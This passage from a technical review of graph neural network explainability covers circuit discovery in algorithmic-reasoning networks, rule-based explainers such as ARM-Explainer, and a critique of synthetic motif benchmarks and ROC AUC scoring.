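The loss sums $|1 - y/\hat{y}|$ over all nodes within two steps of the source, where $y$ is the true distance and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted distance, then averages this sum over graphs. In a graph with 50 such nodes, a sum of 0.0545 would mean an average error of about 0.1% per node. The circuit is therefore sufficient for the network's performance.

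The size of the last figure means little, because the loss grows without limit as the predicted distance approaches 0. A single node with a true distance of 1 and a predicted distance of 0.001 adds 999 to the loss. The figure still confirms that the network fails without the circuit.

The experiment is a good but easy check on MINAR. The penalty during training had pushed nearly all weights outside the circuit towards zero, and ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same 10 connections. Of the four scoring methods, only the slope of the loss with respect to each weight failed to find this set, and it needed 12 connections. Training from four other random starts produced circuits that did the same computation with different neurons.

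The circuit also shrank during training. The full network performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 passes over the training data, when the circuit had 73 connections. The circuit had 31 after 2,000 passes and reached its final form by 3,000. Examining the network after 1,000 passes would have produced a much more complicated explanation of nearly the same behaviour. In a network trained without the weight penalty, the circuit might never shrink to ten connections.

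He and colleagues also trained a network on graphs without self-loops, the edges from each node to itself. The aggregator then covered only the neighbours, so the network had to learn separately to compare the best neighbour's offer with the node's current distance. The circuit grew to 17 connections, and from their weights He and colleagues worked out that the network uses the identity

$$\min(x, y) = x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$$

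where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For $x = 5$ and $y = 3$ this gives $5 - 2 = 3$, and for $x = 3$ and $y = 5$ it gives $3 - 0 = 3$. An explanation subgraph could show that both values mattered, but not how the network compared them.

### A network that used distance to judge reachability

The second experiment trained one network to find shortest distances and to predict whether the source can reach each node. For the reachability task, each node had an additional feature that was 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. On the test graphs, the network had a distance loss of 0.0519 and classified reachability with 100% accuracy.

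MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432, almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The reachability output was

$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where $h$ is the network's internal value for the shortest distance. A positive output means "reachable", so the network gives that answer whenever $h$ is below about 9.04. It had not learned breadth-first search. Unreachable nodes keep a very large distance, so comparing the distance with a threshold was enough to separate them from the others.

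The circuit alone had a distance loss of 0.0499 and a reachability accuracy of 98.31%. Without the circuit, the distance loss rose to 58,038.17 and accuracy fell to 81.98%, the same as answering "reachable" for every node. This is probably because the formula gives 2.6463, which means "reachable", when $h$ falls to 0. The circuit accounts for about nine tenths of the network's improvement in accuracy over that constant answer, so a little of the behaviour depends on other connections.

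He and colleagues say that even a large test set of unfamiliar graphs does not reveal the shortcut. That holds for the graphs they used, but the formula implies that the network should fail when all edge lengths are multiplied by the same large factor. The source can still reach the same nodes, but some distances should exceed the threshold, causing the network to classify reachable nodes as unreachable.

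### What an input subgraph could reveal about the shortcut

He and colleagues did not run GNNExplainer or a similar method on this network, but we can reason about the result from the formula. Suppose for simplicity that $h$ is the distance itself, and that two separate paths of lengths 4 and 8 lead from the source to a node. Either path alone is enough for the network to answer "reachable", and the same is true for a network that really performs breadth-first search. If an explainer returned one of the paths, it would look like a correct explanation for both networks.

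The network's confidence suggests that it uses edge lengths. The shortcut gives "reachable" a probability of 0.81 with only the path of length 4 and 0.58 with only the path of length 8, whereas a network that ignored edge lengths would give both paths the same probability. An explainer that rewards confidence, as GNNExplainer does, should therefore select the shorter path. Someone who compared many explanations might notice this pattern, though they would need a reason to look for it.

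A path of length 12 would be stronger evidence, because on a subgraph that contains only this path, the network would output "unreachable" even though the path connects the node to the source. Testing subgraphs could therefore expose the shortcut if someone deliberately chose long paths. An explainer would not select them, because it searches for subgraphs that preserve the network's output.

An explainer that scales messages might not return a path. Lower weights make distances smaller, which makes the network more confident that the node is reachable. The size penalty also favours lower weights, so every weight in the mask could fall to zero while the prediction stays the same. The empty explanation would correctly describe how the network responds to the mask, but it would not explain the network's prediction on the unmasked graph.

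GNNExplainer's feature mask could reveal more than the subgraph. If hiding the starting distances changed the reachability prediction but hiding the source flag did not, the network would evidently be using the distance input for both tasks. Someone would still need to vary the edge lengths or inspect the weights to find the threshold.

### Seven algorithms in one network

He and colleagues also studied a less tidy network, trained on seven tasks from the CLRS benchmark. Each task had its own input and output layers, but all seven shared the middle part, which had 99,712 connections. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes, the validation graphs 16 and the test graphs 80.

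| Task | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Depth-first search | 70.73% | 36.42% |
| Dijkstra's shortest paths | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim's minimum spanning tree | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Bellman-Ford | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Articulation points | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | 78.68% | 88.22% |

A minimum spanning tree connects all nodes with the smallest total edge length. Articulation points and bridges are nodes and edges whose removal would disconnect the graph.

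The network clearly did not learn all seven algorithms, since it gets most depth-first search predecessors wrong on larger graphs. The scores for articulation points and bridges are also hard to judge without knowing how well always predicting the same class would score, because one class may be much more common than the other.

A circuit can still explain a network that makes mistakes, because the aim is to reproduce the network's predictions. He and colleagues scored each circuit by combining the share of predictions that change when the circuit is removed and the share that stay the same when only the circuit is kept. (The printed formulas have an inequality sign where the figure captions imply an equality sign.) For most tasks, the slope-based methods found better circuits than ranking connections by weight, which had been good enough for the sparse Bellman-Ford network. The simplest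 slope-based method, which uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, often did better than attribution patching, although it was the only method to miss the minimal circuit in the first experiment. The circuit search used graphs like the validation graphs, so it does not explain why performance drops on larger graphs.

Related tasks used overlapping circuits. Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman-Ford, which all depend on edge lengths, shared much of their circuitry. So did depth-first search, articulation points and bridges, where the standard algorithms for the last two are based on depth-first search. He and colleagues suggest that this reuse could explain why training on related tasks together helps.

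The evidence for the second group is weaker. Whether a node is an articulation point or an edge is a bridge depends only on the graph's structure, but the corrupted inputs keep that structure and remove only the node positions, which are numbers that order the nodes. The scores for these two tasks therefore measure how the network responds to losing the positions. Depth-first search also uses the positions, so the overlap may partly come from how the network processes them. He and colleagues mention changing the structure instead for these tasks.

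### Rules in place of subgraphs

In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning*, Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) build the explanation into the network. At each step of an algorithm, their network first predicts a few human-chosen concepts for each node, such as "has been visited" and "has visited neighbours", and then computes its output from those concepts alone. A separate program turns the last part of the network into logical rules. For breadth-first search, one rule is that a node with visited neighbours becomes visited, and another is that the search continues while some unvisited node has a visited neighbour. The method also produced rules for a graph-colouring heuristic and for Kruskal's algorithm, which finds minimum spanning trees, and the rules held on graphs five times larger than the training graphs. Researchers must choose suitable concepts and train the network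 to predict them, so the method cannot explain a network already trained without them. It also cannot handle shortest-path algorithms, because the rules for these need arithmetic such as sums and minimums, which true-or-false concepts cannot express.

ARM-Explainer also returns rules, but it applies them to a trained network. Sharman and Hassini tested it on the hybrid geometric scattering network, the maximum-clique network introduced earlier. They doubt that a subgraph would be a useful explanation for this task, since returning a clique "solves the problem but does not explain it".

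Another reason for doubt is that this network computes probabilities by rescaling the node scores after the last layer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0.5 and 1. If an explainer deletes the first node, the second node's probability drops from 0.5 to 0 even if the remaining scores stay the same. The most natural explanation subgraph, a clique on its own, would give no valid output. All its nodes have the same structural features and so the same score, which means the rescaling would divide zero by zero.

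### How ARM-Explainer finds its rules

ARM-Explainer uses association rule mining, which retailers use to find products that customers often buy together. It describes each node by structural features, such as its degree (number of neighbours), the number of triangles it belongs to and its centrality. Within each graph, it sorts each feature's values into five equal-sized bins, does the same with the network's probabilities, and searches for bins that often occur together.

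Three numbers describe a rule such as "low degree → high probability". Suppose that out of 1,000 nodes, 170 have a low degree, 200 have a high probability (in the top fifth) and 85 have both. The support is the share of nodes with both properties, 0.085. The confidence is the share of low-degree nodes that have a high probability, $85/170 = 0.5$. The lift divides this by the share among all nodes, $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, so a high probability is two and a half times as common among low-degree nodes as among all nodes.

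Sharman and Hassini highlight eight of 60 rules, with a median confidence of 0.49 and a median lift of 2.42. The rules come from test graphs in two collections, Twitter networks and the larger, denser BHOSLIB-DIMACS benchmark graphs. In the table, "high" and "low" mean the top and bottom fifth of a graph's nodes.

| Graphs | Features given to the network | Node property | Predicted probability | Confidence | Lift |
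|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BHOSLIB-DIMACS | 2 | Low degree | High | 0.499 | 2.497 |
| BHOSLIB-DIMACS | 2 | High degree | Low | 0.496 | 2.479 |
| BHOSLIB-DIMACS | 9 | High spread of neighbours' degrees | High | 0.491 | 2.454 |
| BHOSLIB-DIMACS | 9 | Low spread of neighbours' degrees | Low | 0.477 | 2.388 |
| Twitter | 3 | High degree | High | 0.283 | 1.414 |
| Twitter | 3 | Low degree | Low | 0.481 | 2.403 |
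| Twitter | 10 | Many triangles | High | 0.327 | 1.636 |
| Twitter | 10 | Low eigenvector centrality | Low | 0.518 | 2.588 |

Eigenvector centrality is high for nodes whose neighbours are themselves central.

According to the rules, the network tends to favour nodes with many neighbours on Twitter graphs, as expected from a training loss that rewards well-connected nodes, but it favours nodes with few neighbours on BHOSLIB-DIMACS with two features. A developer could take this as a sign that something may be wrong, or that degree means something different in these graphs. The pattern would be much harder to notice from a separate explanation subgraph for each node.

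Sharman and Hassini conclude that ARM-Explainer identifies the important node features "with high confidence", but under the first rule in the table, about half the low-degree nodes do not have a high probability. The rule also covers only about 42% of the high-probability nodes, since 20% of all nodes have a high probability and 8.5% satisfy the rule. The rule describes a tendency and cannot explain an individual prediction.

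Sharman and Hassini don't make clear which nodes they counted. They write that they selected only nodes with probabilities in the top or bottom fifth. Half of those nodes would have a high probability, so a confidence of 0.499 would mean that low degree made no difference. But dividing each rule's confidence by its lift gives a share of about 0.2, so they must have calculated the lift relative to all nodes.

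An association also does not show that the network uses the feature. In the Twitter graphs, the logarithms of a node's degree and of its number of triangles have a correlation of 0.98, so a rule about triangles could describe a network that actually relies on degree. Shuffling one feature among the nodes and running the network again would help show which one it uses.

### Larger cliques after adding features

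According to its subtitle, the paper aims to improve predictions as well as explain them. With two node features, the network found cliques with a median size of 29.5 on the 34 BHOSLIB-DIMACS test graphs. With nine features, the median rose by 22% to 36. Clique size increased on 28 graphs, stayed the same on five and decreased on one.

The 22% figure compares the two medians and overstates the typical gain. The median improvement on a single graph was 7% to 8%. Results on three graphs with an unusually wide spread of degrees improved by 100% or more, including one where the clique grew from 26 nodes to 58. On the Twitter graphs, the median stayed at 13 and the average rose from 15.11 to 15.68. Each comparison uses one trained network per set of features, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

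Sharman and Hassini chose the additional features because they expected nodes in large cliques to have unusual values for some of them. They then trained the new networks and explained both versions, so the explanations did not produce this improvement. The rules showed that the new BHOSLIB-DIMACS network's predictions were associated with one of the added features. Using the rules from one network to choose features for the next would be a more direct test of whether ARM-Explainer helps to improve predictions.

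### Whether earlier work had attempted this

Sharman and Hassini claim to be the first to explain GNN predictions systematically for the maximum clique problem, and none of the earlier work described here contradicts this. Their broader claim to be the first to do so for combinatorial optimisation on graphs in general is overstated.

The clearest counterexample is the paper by Georgiev and colleagues, which is framed as work on combinatorial optimisation and extracts rules for graph colouring, a problem that Sharman and Hassini list as an example. The networks in that paper are interpretable by design, so they would not contradict a narrower claim about explaining existing networks. Metis would, because in 2019 it explained a trained GNN that chose paths through data networks.

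Other earlier studies nearly fit the description, but their tasks are not optimisation problems. Veličković and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on reachability, which is a graph problem. *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2024) applies PGExplainer to a combinatorial task, in which a GNN sorts quivers, a kind of directed graph, into classes related by a rewiring operation. A more accurate claim would be that ARM-Explainer was the first method to explain a trained GNN's clique predictions with rules that apply across many graphs.

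## How synthetic motif benchmarks are built and scored

Most networks have no agreed explanation to check an explainer against, so developers of explainers have relied on synthetic graphs. They plant a small pattern, called a motif, in a random graph, let the motif determine the label, and check whether the explainer returns it.

### Why a planted motif looked like the right answer

MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, illustrates the problem with real data. Ying and colleagues credit GNNExplainer with finding carbon rings and two chemical groups, NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues accept only the two groups, because carbon rings also occur in harmless molecules, and they fault GNNExplainer for returning a ring. In the original SubgraphX experiments, a carbon ring again counts as a success.

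Synthetic labels avoid disagreement about which edges are responsible for a label. If a program labels a node because it sits at the top of a house-shaped motif, that motif is the correct explanation, called a planted ground truth. Because the motif has exact boundaries, a computer can score thousands of explanations against it. NeuroUNSAT's training data are built the same way, with unsatisfiable cores as the motifs.

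The recipe guarantees that the motif explains the label, but we have to assume that it also explains the network's prediction. This assumption fails if the network reaches the label another way.

### How the datasets are built

Ying and colleagues built the first four datasets in the table, and Luo and colleagues added BA-2Motifs. GraphTrail partly recovered the labelling rule for BAMultiShapes.

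| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motifs | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | One random graph with 300 nodes | 80 five-node houses | A node's place in a house, or none |
| BA-Community | Two BA-Shapes graphs | The same houses | The same, and which of the two graphs |
| Tree-Cycles | One binary tree | Six-node cycles | Whether a node is in a cycle |
| Tree-Grid | The same tree | Three-by-three grids | Whether a node is in a grid |
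| BA-2Motifs | Many small random graphs | One house or five-node cycle each | Which motif the graph contains |
| BAMultiShapes | Many small random graphs | Houses, grids and wheels | Whether exactly two of the three shapes occur |

A Barabási–Albert (BA) graph grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many neighbours. This produces a few hubs with very many edges. To make BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues grow a BA graph with 300 nodes, attach 80 houses to randomly chosen nodes, and add one random edge for every ten nodes as noise. A house is a square with a triangle on top, so it has five nodes and six edges. Each node is labelled as the top, middle (often called shoulder) or bottom of a house, or as "not in a house". The nodes have no informative features, so the network has to tell them apart by the structure around them.

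The finished graph has 700 nodes and 2,055 edges, of which 480 belong to houses.

Ying and colleagues describe Tree-Cycles as 80 cycles attached to an eight-level tree, but the published dataset has too few nodes for that many cycles. It has 871 nodes, and a binary tree with eight levels below the root uses 511 of them. The remaining 360 are enough for 60 six-node cycles. Tree-Grid has 1,231 nodes, which fits the same tree with 80 nine-node grids.

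BA-2Motifs turns the task into whole-graph classification. Luo and colleagues give 800 graphs in their text and 1,000 in their table, and later papers use 1,000. The graphs average 25 nodes and about 25.5 edges. A house has six edges, a cycle has five, and one more edge is enough to attach the motif. That leaves about 19 edges for the 20 nodes of the base graph, as many as a tree would have. The motif would then contain the only cycles in the graph, so it stands out far more than a contradiction does in a large formula. The two classes would also differ by one edge in total, so a network could tell them apart by edge count without recognising either motif.

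BAMultiShapes has a clear planted ground truth for only one of its two classes. If a graph contains a house and a grid, those two shapes explain why it belongs to the "exactly two" class. A graph with only a house belongs to the other class because it lacks a second shape, and no subgraph can show a missing shape. A graph with all three shapes also belongs to the other class, and its label would change if any one shape were deleted but not if any two were.

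### Computable answers for molecules

Another way to obtain known explanations is to keep real graphs and create new labels for them. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, labelled molecules by whether they contain certain chemical groups. In one task, positive molecules contain a benzene ring; in another, both a fluoride and a carbonyl group; and in the hardest, an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. A program can find these groups and mark the correct atoms in every positive molecule. If a molecule contains two benzene rings, highlighting either ring or both counts as correct.

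The data contain 1,200 molecules for each combination of groups. In the fluoride and carbonyl task, a quarter of the molecules have both groups, a quarter only fluoride, a quarter only carbonyl, and a quarter neither. A network that detected only fluoride would classify 75% of the molecules correctly, no better than one that always answered "no". The networks selected for the comparison scored above 95%. Planted-motif datasets rarely have a comparable safeguard against such shortcuts.

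Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also include a regression task, which is rare among explainer benchmarks. The target is the output of the Crippen model, a formula that estimates how a molecule divides between water and an oily solvent by adding up a fixed contribution for each type of atom. The correct attribution gives each atom its contribution in the formula, including the sign. The score is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. They concede that a network could predict the target without following the formula, but they consider the network's high accuracy evidence against this. That evidence is weak, since different computations can give nearly the same outputs.

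One study tested gradient-based and similar attribution methods, not mask-learning or Shapley explainers. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping, which calculates each node's contribution from the network's last layer, were the most accurate. Attribution accuracy fell late in training, even when the network was not overfitting. The attribution method had not changed, so a score against known answers depends on the network as well as the method.

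In one experiment, the labels depended only on whether a molecule contained a group $P$, but in successive training sets, a growing share of the molecules with $P$ also contained a second group $Q$. As this share grew, the networks became worse at recognising molecules with $P$ alone and better at recognising those with both groups. A good attribution method should therefore increasingly highlight $Q$ as well, even though $Q$ does not affect the labels. Class activation mapping and integrated gradients followed this change most closely in the simpler networks. The usual motif benchmarks would count highlighting $Q$ as a mistake.

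### What the original papers reported

Ying and colleagues score an explanation as a classification of edges, with motif edges as positives, all other edges as negatives, and the mask weights as prediction scores. Luo and colleagues adopted this set-up and specified the metric as AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge outside the motif. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 on average for a random one.

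| Explainer | Data | Metric | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer (2019) | Four synthetic node datasets | "Explanation accuracy" over edges | 17.1% better than alternatives on average, up to 43.0% on Tree-Grid |
| PGExplainer (2020) | The same four datasets | ROC AUC | Up to 13.0% better than earlier methods |
| PGExplainer (2020) | BA-2Motifs and MUTAG | ROC AUC | Up to 24.7% better than earlier methods |
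| SubgraphX (2021) | BA-Shapes, BA-2Motifs, molecules and sentences | Fidelity | Best in five of six experiments, slightly behind PGExplainer on BA-Shapes |

The first three rows compare explanations with a known answer, while fidelity depends only on the network's output, so these results do not form a single ranking. SubgraphX returns a set of nodes without a weight for each edge, so it provides no edge ranking for calculating ROC AUC. Its original experiments compared explanations with the planted motifs only in pictures.

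Relative gains also depend on how well the best earlier method scored. AUC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 24.7% means the best earlier method scored at most 0.80 on that dataset.

PGExplainer's advantage has not held up well in later experiments. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks: A Taxonomic Survey* (2020) reran several methods on BA-Shapes and BA-Community and found PGExplainer less promising than originally reported, in line with a separate reproducibility study. GNNExplainer had the highest ROC AUC on BA-Community. In the 2025 attack experiments of Li, Geisler and colleagues, GNNExplainer also outperformed PGExplainer before any attack.

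### Why ROC AUC can be high when the explanation is wrong

Suppose an explainer has to find a house motif with six edges. It gives its six highest weights to irrelevant edges, the next six to the house's edges, and lower weights to everything else. An explanation made of the top six edges then contains no part of the house.

The ROC AUC depends on the number of irrelevant edges, $n$. Each house edge ranks below six of them and above the rest, so the ROC AUC is $(n-6)/n$.

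| Irrelevant edges | House edges in the top six | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.35 |

Precision is the share of returned edges that belong to the motif, and recall is the share of motif edges that the explainer returned. The precision-recall AUC summarises precision as the cut-off moves down the ranking. A common way to calculate it averages the precision at each position where a motif edge appears. Here the house edges are in positions 7 to 12, which gives

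$$\tfrac{1}{6}\left(\tfrac{1}{7}+\tfrac{2}{8}+\tfrac{3}{9}+\tfrac{4}{10}+\tfrac{5}{11}+\tfrac{6}{12}\right) \approx 0.35$$

Adding irrelevant edges at the bottom of the ranking raises the ROC AUC but leaves this average unchanged. The ROC AUC correctly reflects that ranking the house's edges 7th to 12th out of 306 is much better than chance. But someone who sees only the top six edges gets no benefit from the hundreds that the explainer correctly ranked last.

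Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, measured how much this matters by training a three-layer network and scoring GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. The recall columns show recall when the explanation keeps the top 6 or 20 edges.

| Node explained | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
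| House top | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| House shoulder | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| House bottom | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Cycle node | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

For house shoulders, a ROC AUC of 0.98 looks nearly perfect, yet a six-edge explanation contains only about half of the house.

The last two rows suggest that class imbalance is the cause. GNNExplainer recovered a similar share of the motif for house bottoms and cycle nodes, but its ROC AUC was 0.93 for house bottoms and 0.71 for cycle nodes. Houses are attached to a graph with hubs, so three rounds of message passing can reach many irrelevant edges. Cycles are attached to a binary tree, where each node has at most three tree neighbours, so there are few irrelevant edges to rank last.

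ROC AUC also depends only on the order of the weights. In *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, one configuration on BA-2Motifs had an AUC of 0.69 even though its masks covered an average of 1% of the edges, or about a quarter of an edge per graph.

The precision-recall AUC of a random ranking is roughly equal to the share of motif edges, which is about 0.02 with 6 house edges among 306 and 0.33 with 6 among 18. The same AUC can therefore be impressive for one node and mediocre for another. Reporting it next to the score of a random ranking would avoid that confusion.

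### An explanation size taken from the answer

The six-edge cut-off matches the size of the motifs, since a house and a six-node cycle each have exactly six edges. It follows Ying and colleagues, who match the explanation's size to the motif's, as Luo and colleagues also do for their example pictures. Himmelhuber and colleagues object that this leaks information about the answer into the explanation, since a user would not normally know the motif's size.

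The leak affects pictures, recall and any other measure that needs a cut-off, but not ROC AUC, which uses the whole ranking. It also hides how much the results depend on the number of edges kept. Keeping 20 edges raises recall for house tops from 0.65 to 0.98, but at most 6 of those edges can belong to the house, so at least 70% of the explanation is irrelevant by the benchmark's standard.

Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend searching over explanation sizes on a test set to find the best one. This still leaks the answer if sizes are judged by their agreement with the motif. Judging them by whether the network keeps its prediction would avoid the leak, and could also be done for a formula or a route with no planted motif.

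They also checked whether the network still made the same prediction on the thresholded subgraph. On BA-Shapes, the predicted label changed for 18% of PGExplainer's explanations, 19% of GNNExplainer's and 39% of CF-GNNExplainer's. The 39% is the least damaging result because CF-GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the prediction, so it aims for necessity rather than the sufficiency that this check measures.

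GNNExplainer aims to find subgraphs that are sufficient to preserve the model's prediction, but its six-edge explanations for house tops changed the label 66% of the time. By the benchmark's measure these were its best explanations, because they recovered more of the house than its explanations for other nodes did. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest testing the final subgraph and moving on to the next-best explanation if the label has changed.

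### Parts of a house that are enough

The house motif may also be the wrong explanation for a particular network's prediction. Himmelhuber and colleagues ran their network on different parts of the graph and measured the entropy of its prediction, which is lower when the network is more certain.

| What the network receives | Top | Shoulder | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
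| The full neighbourhood | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The network was slightly more certain about shoulders when given the full neighbourhood than when given the house. Seeing the house made it hardly more certain about tops than seeing the node alone. If the values use natural logarithms, the maximum for four classes is 1.39, so the network was close to undecided about tops even with the full neighbourhood. That may be why their labels changed so easily, and a more confident network might give different results.

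Low entropy can also mean confidence in the wrong class, so Himmelhuber and colleagues checked the predicted labels too. For left shoulders, the whole house led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. The triangle at the top of the house and the square below it did too, with similarly low entropy. Either part has fewer edges than the house, so it would be a better explanation if the aim is to find the smallest sufficient subgraph.

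This makes the recall figures hard to interpret. The triangle has three of the house's six edges, so an explainer that picked those three and three irrelevant edges would have a recall of 0.5. GNNExplainer's recall for shoulders was 0.51. It may have missed half of the evidence, or it may have found everything the network needed. Precision-recall AUC cannot distinguish these cases either, because it also counts the whole house as the correct answer.

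As a remedy, Himmelhuber and colleagues propose testing several candidate motifs around a node and using the one with the lowest entropy and the most correct predictions as the ground truth. The ground truth would then be specific to a network and class. But the search can find only motifs that someone has listed. It also selects subgraphs by nearly the same criterion that GNNExplainer optimises, so it could favour GNNExplainer over explainers that optimise other criteria.

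### Benchmarks still in use

Later researchers reused both the datasets and the scoring. *DAG Matters! GFlowNets Enhanced Explainer For Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses Ying and colleagues' four datasets, along with BA-2Motifs and a molecule dataset, and scores explanations by AUC. Proszewska and Siddharth list the criteria used in 19 earlier papers on GNN explanations in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026). Eleven of those papers, including one from 2025, compare explanations with a known answer.

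Some researchers now use the datasets more cautiously. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026), which presents networks designed to be interpretable, uses a regenerated version of BA-2Motifs with exact labels for the motif nodes. It adds two other datasets, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits, because of the benchmark's known instabilities. Its main score is the Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Li, Geisler and colleagues used for edges, applied here to nodes.

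| Method on BA-2Motifs | Jaccard index | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| B-cos network | 0.84 | 0.96 |

An explanation with three of the five motif nodes has a Jaccard index of 0.43, and one with four has 0.67. GNNExplainer therefore typically found three or four of them, compared with an average of one for a random choice. GNNExplainer and integrated gradients also rank differently under the two metrics, although the Jaccard difference is small relative to the variation between runs. Every network classified the test graphs perfectly, so the differences do not come from prediction errors. Groß and colleagues still set the explanation size to the size of the motif, defending this as a way to compare methods without choosing a threshold.

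Other modifications make the task itself harder. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduces BA-4motifs, a dataset with two labels and two motifs per label. A graph can then contain more than one valid explanation, and according to the paper, an ideal explainer returns one of the motifs present. Scoring every motif edge as a positive would penalise that explainer, so the paper uses a separate measure of how well an explanation covers a motif.

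Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, still use BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and BA-2Motifs. They add a dataset with the nearly identical name BA-4Motifs, but theirs has four labels with one motif each: a cycle, a house, a four-node clique and a five-node clique. To test whether methods can cope with incomplete motifs, they also create another variant of BA-2Motifs, in which they remove one motif edge from a third of the graphs and give those graphs a separate label.

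The last variant needs care because removing the edge between a house's shoulders leaves a five-node cycle. The graph would then contain an intact cycle but carry the label for a broken motif. The same overlap affects the original BA-2Motifs, where the cycle is the other class's motif. Only the shoulder edge distinguishes a house from a cycle, yet the standard scoring gives all six of the house's edges equal credit.

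## Why an explainer can score well when the network does not use the motif

Every BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, but graphs with a cycle have 25 edges and graphs with a house have 26. The average number of neighbours per node, or average degree, is therefore 2 for cycle graphs and 2.08 for house graphs. A network can compute this average with one round of message passing. If every node starts with the value 1 and sums its neighbours' values, the result is its number of neighbours, and a readout that averages over the nodes gives the average degree. A network that predicts "house" when the average degree is above 2.04 classifies every graph correctly without detecting a house or a cycle.

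The benchmark assigns this network the same correct explanation as a network that detects houses. Let $M(G)$ be the motif in a graph $G$, $y(G)$ the label and $f(G)$ the network's prediction. The dataset is built so that $y(G)$ depends only on $M(G)$, and high accuracy means that $f(G) = y(G)$ on nearly all test graphs. Whether the network relies on the motif depends on what $f$ returns for other graphs, in which the motif is damaged but everything else, including the number of edges, is unchanged. A motif score compares the explanation with $M(G)$ and never uses $f$, so it measures how well the explanation matches the way the dataset was built.

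The score can understate or overstate how faithful an explainer is to the network. For the network that averages degrees, each edge adds $2/25 = 0.08$ to the average, so a faithful explainer gives all edges the same weight. Its ROC AUC is 0.5, no better than a random ranking. By contrast, a procedure that repeatedly deletes nodes with only one neighbour, until no such nodes remain, scores 1 without running the network. The base graph is a tree, so the procedure removes all of it and leaves exactly the motif.

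### Five pitfalls

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes several ways in which the comparison with a planted motif fails. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises them under four headings, the last covering two separate problems.

One pitfall is the bias term, a constant that a network adds to a score whatever the input. A network can answer "cycle" by default and switch to "house" only when it finds evidence of a house. Nothing in a cycle graph then causes the answer "cycle", so an explainer that doesn't return the cycle is right. *DT+GNN* (2022) shows this in a network made of decision trees, whose rules people can read. The network was trained to tell houses from cycles but learned only what a house is. Its explanations matched the planted motif for houses but not for cycles.

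Redundant evidence causes a different error. If part of a motif is enough for the prediction, as Himmelhuber and colleagues found for the triangle or square in a house, a faithful explanation can leave out the rest. On Tree-Cycles, the decision-tree network recognises a cycle node by whether its neighbours have exactly two neighbours each. This works because only the root of a binary tree has exactly two. The evidence covers the four cycle edges nearest to the node, so an explanation that returned only those edges would have a recall of 4/6.

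A benchmark can also have a trivial answer. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walker visits them. The walker starts at the node being explained, keeps moving to a random neighbour and sometimes jumps back to the start. Suppose it starts at the top of a house whose only link to the base graph is at a bottom node. It cannot leave the house in the first two steps, and without a jump, the probability that it leaves in the third is only 1/18. The house's nodes therefore tend to rank highly whatever the network does.

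Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found in *GraphFramEx* that personalised PageRank performed best on synthetic benchmarks, ahead of the explainers. Gradient-based methods did better on tasks with more complex graph structure. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) add in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* that even a random node or edge recovers the ground truth in some existing datasets. These results show that a method can score well without any information about the network, though they do not show that the explainers' own answers were wrong.

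If a network performs poorly, a mismatch between the explanation and the true answer may come from the network's errors rather than the explainer's. The seven-task network that He and colleagues searched for circuits got most depth-first search predecessors wrong on larger graphs, so comparing its explanations with the true predecessors would mostly measure its mistakes. An architecture can also force a network to process nodes outside the planted answer. In the maximum-clique network, for example, the final rescaling makes every node's probability depend on the nodes with the highest and lowest scores, wherever they are in the graph.

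Faber and colleagues still recommend synthetic data with known answers, but with the answers better chosen, and they built three benchmarks of this kind. They keep known answers because they also distrust tests that delete the explanation and measure the change in output. Deleting one of two sufficient motifs does not change the output, and deletion can produce graphs unlike the training data.

### Infection, saturation and community

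In the infection benchmark, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and the network must predict each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the path between them. Bellman-Ford computes these distances with every infected node as a source and every edge of length 1, so this task is much closer to algorithmic reasoning than detecting a planted house motif is. He and Mishne used a version of the benchmark to compare GNNExplainer with the sign rule.

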